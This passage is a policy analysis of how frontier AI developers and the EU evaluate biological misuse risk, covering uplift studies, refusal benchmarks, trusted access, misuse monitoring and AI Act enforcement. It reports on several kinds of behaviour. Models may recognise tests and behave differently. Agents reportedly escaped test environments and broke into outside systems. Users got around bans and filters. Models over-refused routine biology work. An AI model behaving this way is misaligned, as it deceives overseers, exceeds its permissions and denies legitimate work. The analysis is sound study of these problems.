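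Anthropic seems to have treated doubt differently at its two thresholds. In 2025, it applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. In 2026, it has concluded that its models haven't crossed the higher one, despite considerable doubt. The gentic.news article argues that gaps in measurement make a "not crossed" finding more likely, and proposes intermediate warning levels that would call for action on partial evidence. Google DeepMind's alert levels already work this way. The article's criticism of the classification seems fair, though Anthropic's decision to add protections anyway weakens it somewhat.

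Another drawback of requiring proof of danger is that a company that tests less will find less. Epoch AI pointed out that developers have an incentive to underreport biological abilities or test for them poorly, since a worrying result means extra work and restrictions. In June 2025, it found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, four of the eight companies it examined, had run any biological evaluations. If developers had to prove safety instead, having no tests would count against a release.

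### A decision rule set in advance

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which was meant to replace some of this judgement with a rule. They reasoned that the thresholds in company policies share three elements: a user who isn't an expert, reliable help towards a weapon, and expert-level instruction that makes a material difference. They turned each element into something a study could measure.

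The framework needs three inputs. Evaluators first define who counts as a non-expert. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field, or have equivalent experience. They then define the scope of the threat, here planning exercises that cover several stages of a hypothetical attack with at least 100 casualties. Finally, they have technical specialists and experts on terrorism and crime rate the plans without knowing which ones had a model's help.

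Participants work in three groups:

- A crossover group plans with ordinary internet search on the first day and revises its plans with the model on the second.
- A control group plans with internet search only.
- A treatment group has the model from the start.

The study measures uplift in two ways. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans people wrote from scratch with the model and without it. "Revisionist" uplift is how much people improved an existing plan once they had the model. In at least one part of the study, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions.

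Uplift counts as material if the improvement on at least one measure is statistically significant at the 5% level, after correcting for testing many measures at once, and is at least 10% of that measure's range. That is one point on an 11-point scale, or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions apply to generative and revisionist uplift.

Even then, the model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets three more conditions. Experts must rate at least 10% of a sample as expert-level instruction. More than 70% of the plans must involve specific technical guidance from the model. The experts' estimates of success must also exceed a level based on the record of real attempts.

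Gupta and colleagues applied the rule to an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants across the four CBRN fields, including 139 in biology. They found no material uplift in biology, which showed the weakest signs of risk of the four fields. Experts rated 19% of the biological sample as expert-level or better, nearly twice the required share, but their estimates of success were below the threshold.

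Only the radiological results exceeded all the criteria. The developer then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat of the study the model no longer exceeded all the criteria. The framework therefore worked as a release condition at least once, though outside biology.

The rule's main strength is that evaluators set the criteria before they see the results, so a developer can't decide afterwards that a worrying number is acceptable. But the rule requires evidence of danger, so a model passes if the study merely fails to detect uplift. Requiring two significant results makes such a failure more likely. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. The equivalence tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would instead require evidence that any uplift is too small to matter.

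The 10% requirement also works poorly for rare outcomes. If experts thought a model raised a plan's chance of success from 1% to 5%, that would be a fivefold increase but only four percentage points, so it would not count as material. That seems too lenient for biological misuse, where the baseline is low and the possible harm is very large.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimates of success are experts' opinions about documents. The researchers chose the 10% and 70% cut-offs for the further tests in discussion with experts, and they expect to adjust the scoring and thresholds as models improve. The method is also expensive because each plan receives four to six ratings. They suggest that AI systems could rate the plans first, with people checking the results.

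### Do the tests measure the risk?

A decision rule is only as good as the measurements that go into it. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that AI researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were abilities. Some statistical methods meant to extract a model's underlying abilities from many scores mostly measure its size. Kearns studied general benchmarks, but the problem is bigger in biology, where even a valid measure of ability does not directly measure risk.

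Epoch AI concluded in June 2025 that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It considered low scores reassuring but high scores ambiguous, because benchmarks nearly always leave out real-world complications. It also thought the evaluations left sceptics' two main arguments unanswered, namely that the work requires hands-on skill and well-equipped laboratories.

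It didn't fully accept those arguments either. Virologists don't seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Later trials of novices tested part of the argument about skill, with mixed results, but participants were given a laboratory.

The main theme of Turner's 2026 review, which draws on hundreds of papers, is the gap between test scores and real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. He was writing more than a year after Epoch AI's analysis, and after many new benchmarks and several trials, but he still thought more work was needed to connect the scores to the risk.

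Some newer evidence suggests that the scores carry information. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers. Many tasks were no longer useful, but a harder set still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. That link to risk is still a theory. The findings make it less likely that models are only getting better at easy trivia, and they would help evaluators decide which tests to keep.

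Reassuring results also deserve some distrust because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its misalignment assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The usual reply to the critics is that a precautionary decision needs only enough evidence to justify the burden of the safeguards, not a good estimate of risk. Epoch AI accepted this argument for Opus 4. It thought the evaluations made the danger plausible without establishing it, and that Anthropic was therefore "largely justified" in turning on the ASL-3 protections. In the formula above, a small *p* is enough to justify safeguards when *C* is small and *H* is very large.

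This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in May 2025, because the company could still sell the model and the extra measures targeted a narrow set of tasks. It is a weaker defence of keeping a model off the market, where *C* is much higher. A developer of an open-weight model may have to choose between accepting the risk and withholding the parameters.

A precautionary approach also doesn't specify when to relax a safeguard. If plausible danger justifies the safeguard and no available test can show that the danger is implausible, the safeguard stays permanently, however many harmless questions it blocks. Developers could avoid this by stating in advance which results, perhaps from a large trial with novices, would lead them to loosen or tighten their safeguards.

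## Judging safeguards when they are the condition for release

Once a developer accepts that a model may have passed a capability threshold, the decision to release it depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which more capability tests can't settle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence no longer supports that assurance for its current models. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic's tests had found that Claude Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". Anthropic's case for releasing it therefore depended on the accompanying filters, which restricted much of biology.

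*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of company reports, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and pointed to safeguards in response. The review found decent published evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind's report included almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI said it used filters but did not explain what they were.

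Governments weren't well prepared to judge claims about safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable, some people feared that users could get around its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials improvised and raised their concerns informally.

### The layers

Developers usually combine trained refusals, classifiers and account controls because any one of them can fail. They then monitor for misuse that these layers missed, often by analyzing many conversations together. Anthropic also lists among its protections a rapid-response process and a bug bounty, which pays people who report weaknesses.

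It isn't clear which combination of safeguards works best. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) doesn't recommend one, because researchers are still working out how to measure whether safeguards withstand new kinds of attack. One layer can compensate for another, as the classifiers did when an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain requests. Testing a single layer can therefore make a product look more or less safe than it is.

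### Counting both kinds of mistake

A safeguard can let a dangerous request through or block a legitimate one. If evaluators counted only missed dangerous requests, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score, as would a model with no safeguards if they counted only blocked legitimate requests.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio benchmark that measures both. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when they come from general users, and answer the other 144. The 398 include 249 prompts on a narrow range of very dangerous topics and 149 on dual-use research that verified scientists may need to discuss. The 144 include ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

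Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from 10 developers in the spring and early summer of 2026, and gave each model every prompt ten times. On the first set of prompts, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, and seven other Claude models also exceeded 90%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate, at 47.1%.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of any model, and its mistakes were mostly on questions close to dangerous subjects. The strictest models blocked the most harmless questions, so there does seem to be a trade-off, but it isn't fixed. Between May and July, the share of the first set that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter, and the model still answered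 almost all the harmless questions.

In contrast, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same weeks and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. A release condition that required safeguard tests only at launch would have missed these changes.

An average can also hide poor performance on a single theme. On one dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, most of the 52 models answered every question. For each of the four strictest models, that theme accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes on the first set.

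The small capability gap between open-weight and closed models limits what any one company's safeguards can achieve. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead. The least strict model in the study answered 379 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. Someone Claude refuses may therefore get an answer from another model.

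Strict safeguards can still be useful despite this, because the benchmark records only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether it was correct. A weak model that answers everything may give bad advice. Safeguards on a leading model matter most for help that only a leading model can give, but only until open-weight models catch up.

A more important limit for release decisions is that BioTIER uses single questions in English and does not try to get around the safeguards. A high score shows that a model refuses the right requests when someone asks openly, but not that its safeguards would withstand a determined user.

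### Why refusal rates mislead

A high refusal rate could mean that a model is good at recognising danger or that it refuses most biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) was designed to distinguish the two. It has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three, and each group poses the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more hazardous organism, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Since the task stays the same, a difference in refusals should reflect how the model judges the biological risk.

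They measured discrimination with Youden's *J*, the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero. The table gives *J* in percentage points for some of the 19 models they tested in May 2026.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
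| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but hardly distinguished riskier prompts from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as many and distinguished them best. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than Opus 4.6, but nearly all the extra refusals were for harmless work, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. The higher refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.7 is safer.

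*J* also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is debatable. Weidener and colleagues gave these prompts a legitimate research context, and someone developing an antitoxin might reasonably want an answer to some of them. A separate set of 15 plainly harmful prompts shows more clearly whether models fail to refuse dangerous requests. Eight models refused at least 95% of these, and three refused almost none. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the harmful prompts but only 17% of the dual-use ones, which looks more like a permissive policy than a broken safeguard.

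In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional ones with a concealed hazard, which an agent would notice only by reasoning about the biology. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

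Most of these refusals came from the company's filters before the model had reasoned about the task. The filters seem to have reacted more to a request's wording than to its risk. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was risky, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught slightly more of the hazards, but this result is preliminary because the filters blocked so many attempts. Wintermute and colleagues also note that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so the right refusal rate for them isn't necessarily zero.

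GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's harmless questions, but 44% of the routine agent tasks and 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts. The rates probably differ because BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, while the other two benchmarks use the kind of work a professional biologist would do. SecureBio's conclusion that few models refuse too much may therefore hold for students and curious members of the public, but not for scientists. It may also be out of date even for simple questions, since one Anthropic model answered few of them in SecureBio's October tracking.

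Refusal rates also don't show which safeguard caused the refusals. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) looked at biology assistants that combine a company's model with a second filter added by someone else. Two Claude models refused 33.1% and 32.0% of legitimate questions before any added filter ran, and no setting of the second filter could bring the total refusal rate below those levels.

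In one of Mahato's studies, two added filters passed a test that required them to intervene more on dual-use prompts than on benign ones. But the company's own refusals had already produced a difference of 55.3 percentage points. One filter added nothing to it, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. An evaluator who looked only at the final answers would have credited both filters with a difference that the refusals produced. Mahato doesn't claim that any of these systems reduced biological risk, because none of the measurements could show that.

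### GovAI's proposed standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* starts from the problem that nobody has an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the share of harmless prompts blocked.
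2. Report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when that happens.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as uplift increases, even between one capability threshold and the next.
5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment and to changes.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
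7. Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's restrictions.

The benchmarks above support the first recommendation well. A breakdown by topic would reveal the theme that most models answered freely, and counting blocked harmless prompts would distinguish Kimi K2.6 from Grok 4.20. The second recommendation covers how a model performs after a bypass, which those benchmarks leave out. This matters because bypassing a safeguard might also make the model's answers worse, and an attacker would then gain less.

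The third recommendation would change release decisions most. A company may offer the same model through a public app, an interface for software developers and a less restricted version for scientists. It may also let its own contractors use the model with the filters off, as Anthropic did until April 2026. A single verdict on the model could be right for the app but wrong for the other routes. Under GovAI's approach, the company could release the model through one route while holding back another.

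GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for each layer to indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. Safeguards that stop a novice might do little against a well-funded laboratory, so a level is more informative than a pass or fail. A capability threshold could then require a particular level, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 protections.

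Scores for the separate layers will be hard to combine sensibly. Averaging them could let a good filter hide the absence of monitoring, while using the lowest score would penalise a system whose strong classifiers make up for weak refusals. Testing the whole system against realistic attackers avoids both problems, but it takes longer and depends on the testers' skill. GovAI calls its framework preliminary and says that current evaluations mostly examine safeguards on the model itself, not access controls or monitoring after release.

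### Trusted access for biologists

Trusted access is meant to reduce both kinds of mistake by considering who is asking. A developer checks a researcher's identity and institution, then lifts some of the restrictions that apply to everyone else. To compensate, the developer can watch these accounts more closely or require the institution to supervise their use.

Under BioTIER's categories, for example, Marshall and colleagues would let anyone ask the harmless questions and give verified scientists access to dual-use research. Models would refuse the most dangerous topics for everyone except specially vetted people who test whether protections work. A scientist with trusted access could still face extra limits on work with the most tightly regulated organisms.

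Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised trusted access to fix this.

Biologists have complained about the restrictions. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who worked on BioSecBench-Refusal. In May 2026 he said of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration." The post *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes similar trouble with work meant to prevent disease, and discusses whether models could recognise good intentions. These are individual accounts, but the high refusal rates on routine research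 tasks suggest such experiences are common.

Trusted access has drawn a new complaint, that it favours well-known institutions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, posted on OpenAI's forum, a researcher objected that the company's programme left ordinary academics outside major research centres, including scientists in Brazil, with blanket refusals. The objection is serious because a company can verify a famous university much more easily than a small laboratory in a country where it has no staff. If vetting follows reputation, the weakest models will go to the scientists who already have the fewest other resources.

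Vetting has security problems too. Marshall and colleagues mention shared or faked credentials, uneven supervision across institutions and the difficulty of verifying someone's intentions as well as their identity. They say that other fields already verify users by institution, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity.

### What monitoring found after release

The best public evidence of what monitoring adds is Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform.

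| Work | What the filters did | What the investigation added |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked the requests | A link to a platform serving dozens of life scientists |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of use on two weaker models |
| Funding application for research on poxviruses | Let it through | A link to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
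| Collection of venom components for drug design | Mostly let it through | A link to a state-supported programme |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Mostly let it through | Requests to keep progress reports vague about what was being studied |

All five cases involved people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, or services that supplied them. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and all the work had possible medical or defensive uses. The filters assessed individual requests, whereas the investigators could consider the institution, the accounts and the pattern of work over several weeks. In the first case, the filters had already worked as intended, but the investigators still uncovered a much larger operation.

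In the bird flu case, the stronger Claude models blocked the researcher's work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help. But they are the Claude models with conspicuously low scores on BioTIER, where they refused 28.1% and 41.1% of the prompts they should have refused. A developer therefore needs to judge its older and smaller models as well as the one it is about to release, particularly as its small models become more capable.

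The toxin cases passed through Anthropic's classifiers because the company had built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. These users were trained scientists working on new compounds, which is closer to the concern behind Anthropic's higher threshold. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes.

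That conclusion seems right about classifiers but optimistic about vetting. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and would probably have passed a simple employment check. Anthropic could exclude these users because of their location. A programme open to scientists worldwide would have to make harder judgements about which institutions and projects to trust.

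These cases don't show how often misuse occurs, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody knows how many concerning projects the search missed. The five cases are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's strongest safeguards, because none of them involved Fable or Mythos models.

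*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw the cases as evidence that state-linked groups doing significant dual-use research routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. Anthropic said that developers would need to retain data and have information about accounts and institutions to spot misuse. Such monitoring can conflict with the privacy that universities and drug companies want for unpublished work. It is also impossible for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer can't observe them.

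Misuse can continue after a developer detects it. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the platform's operator regained access within days, and the virus research continued with editorial help from Claude. The operator also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. If a release depends partly on monitoring, evaluators should ask how quickly the developer detects misuse, how long its bans keep users out, and whether it warns other companies, as Anthropic says it did here.

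## European Union: risk assessment as a condition of market access

Companies can change their own safety policies, but developers of the most advanced models also have legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires them to test those models, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and they decide for themselves how much biological risk is acceptable.

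### Which models the law covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the law, a model is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and it has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

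A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model without being notified, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas nobody knows what a model can do in biology until someone tests it. But computing power is only a rough guide to biological danger. A protein-design tool may need far less of it and isn't general-purpose, so these duties would not normally apply. The capability condition is also relative to the best models. A small model that could help novices might not meet it because better models exist, even if it would have qualified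 two years earlier.

Open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as closed ones. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, so Anthropic does not yet have to meet these requirements for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

### What the Act itself requires

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
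- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

The article doesn't mention biology, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) lists CBRN incidents among the large-scale harms that developers must address. The article also doesn't set a maximum score for models or require an outside evaluator. It calls for standardised methods, but evaluators still disagree about which biological tests are informative.

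The duty to report incidents will probably reveal little about biological misuse, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death, serious damage to health or serious harm to property. The five cases in Anthropic's September misuse report probably wouldn't count, because nobody has linked them to any such harm. A regulator that wanted early warning would also need reports of near misses.

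### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these short duties into a procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues were among the independent experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

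A signatory first writes a framework for assessing and managing risk and submits it to the AI Office. It then follows five steps for each model.

When identifying risks, every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer must therefore consider biological misuse even if it thinks such misuse is unlikely. CBRN risk includes both making an attack easier for more people and making its effects worse.

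The developer tests the AI model, combines the results with an analysis of how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The Code lists question sets, red-teaming and studies of human uplift among its examples of suitable methods. The developer chooses which methods to use, so it may never run a trial with novices.

The developer sets **acceptance criteria** by defining risk tiers and deciding which are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and defined in advance, so that a developer can't adjust its tolerance just before a launch. The criteria must also include a safety margin, because safeguards can fail and tests can miss capabilities.

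A signatory should release the model only if it finds all the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, or add safeguards, and then assess it again.

The developer must submit a Model Report to the AI Office by the time of release, though in some circumstances it can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. In the report, the developer must justify the decision to proceed and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found no concrete conditions of this kind in the three public reports they examined in 2025. The Code may therefore give the AI Office information that other outsiders lack, but the public may see only a summary.

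The third step is hard to reconcile with some company policies. Anthropic signed the Code, but its own policy relies on expert judgement and sets no score in advance for the biological thresholds. Either the framework it gives the AI Office is more specific than that policy, or "measurable" can be interpreted loosely.

### Outside evaluators and signatories

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves, with two exceptions. The first applies if, for the risk in question, the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already met the Code's conditions for comparison. The second applies if the signatory started searching early enough but still can't find a qualified evaluator. This second exception could matter in biology, where few organisations have both the expertise and the secure facilities.

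These evaluators give evidence but have no veto. If one of them thinks the biological risk is unacceptable, the developer can disagree and proceed, though the AI Office should see the evaluator's report if one is available.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes Meta as the notable exception among the leading Western developers. Meta still has the same legal duties but must make its own case that it meets them.

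### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers increase in strength:

1. It can demand documents and other information, with a deadline.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can request new safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
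4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

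The third power is worded as a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Under Article 93, the Commission can request new safeguards for a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Requests to restrict or withdraw a model don't have that condition, only the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission might therefore be able to request a withdrawal without completing an evaluation, but a developer would surely challenge that in court.

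The second power gives the Commission more secure access than voluntary evaluators have, because a developer that refuses it risks a fine.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the European Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. These dialogues are probably the quickest way to improve a company's tests, but outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has accepted a weak biological assessment or privately made the company fix it.

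The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers. This could help if a company left an alarming biological result out of its report, because its employees might be the only people who knew.

### A hypothetical model with an unacceptable result

Suppose a developer has signed the Code. The developer's framework allows a public release only if skilled testers can't get past the safeguards to obtain help that would significantly benefit a novice. In testing, the model gives such help when it has no safeguards, and the testers repeatedly get past the safeguards when they are in place.

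| Stage | What the law requires | What the developer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Whether to argue that the model is an exception |
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Which biological tests to run and how hard to push |
| Comparing the result with the criteria | Assess systemic risk | How much risk is acceptable, and whether the result exceeds it |
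| Responding | Mitigate the risk | Whether to add filters, limit access or withhold the model |
| Release | Keep documentation for the AI Office | Whether the new safeguards are good enough |
| Commission intervention | Supply information and access, and comply with measures or risk a fine | Whether to offer commitments or go to court |

Under the Code, a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable has promised not to release the model until it has reduced that risk. It could strengthen the filters and repeat the tests, or offer the biological abilities only to vetted institutions. It could also launch the model only outside the EU, since the Act's duties depend on the model being placed on the EU market.

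The developer might also decide that the test exaggerated the danger, perhaps because the testers knew more than a novice would. That could be a fair scientific judgement or an excuse. Setting the criteria in advance makes an excuse harder to defend, but the developer still interprets the result before release.

If the developer released the model anyway, it would break its promise under the Code, but the Code isn't law. The Commission would have to show that the developer had breached a legal duty, most likely the duty to mitigate systemic risk. A company that hadn't signed the Code would face the same legal test without having promised to stop. The Act requires mitigation, but it doesn't set a level of biological risk above which a model must stay off the market.

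The burden of proof therefore shifts at release from the signatory, which must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, to the Commission, which must justify intervening. Intervention is hard to justify when the evidence is ambiguous, as it has often been in biology. A developer with a permissive but carefully argued framework could probably release a model on such evidence, and the Commission would have difficulty proving the developer wrong.

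### How this differs from prior approval

Under the AI Act, a developer can put a model on the market without prior approval unless the Commission intervenes. If the AI Office first reads the biological assessment on launch day, people will already be using the model while officials decide whether they have concerns. Even a quick recall of an open-weight model would come too late to retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

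The Act does require prior approval elsewhere. A company must get a national authority to approve its testing plan before it tests certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in employment or education, in real-world conditions. In some cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Legislators could have written a similar rule for models with systemic risk but chose supervision instead.

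Without an approval system, the AI Office can concentrate on the most worrying models and doesn't delay the rest. Approving models would require officials who could judge every major model quickly, and Bertuzzi reports that the office has limited resources and competes with private companies for staff. The office plans to draw on the Scientific Panel and specialist safety firms.

A model's availability in the EU shows that its developer considered the risk acceptable and that the Commission hasn't had the model removed. It doesn't show that anyone in government has examined the biological evidence, so Bertuzzi seems too generous in suggesting that Europeans can, at least in theory, trust that an available model is safe to use.

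### Does the law cover testing before release?

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market (Article 2(8)). Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, therefore treats such models as outside the Act.

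*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, lawyers used the exemption to question how far the Commission's authority extends. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accident during a simulated exercise doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well, even though the agents broke into real systems. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, conducted to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

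The Act's text also offers good support for the Commission's position. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify can arise as soon as a developer learns that its model will meet the condition, which may be months before release. These provisions would have little apparent purpose if the Act had no effect until release.

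One way to reconcile them is to read the duties as becoming enforceable when a company puts a model on the market, but then covering risks that arose during its development. On that reading, a company that released a model without biological tests couldn't defend itself by arguing that testing is exempt research. The exemption would therefore barely weaken the Act's conditions for an ordinary public release.

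It would matter much more for a model that stayed inside the company. Suppose a developer found alarming biological abilities, cancelled the launch and kept using the model for its own research. Someone could still steal the model, and employees could misuse it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no power to demand the test results or examine the model. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

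### The planned investigations

The Commission's first reported use of its new powers came by early September 2026. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent several unnamed leading developers requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Both subjects matter for biological safeguards, though no public account describes a request specifically about biology.

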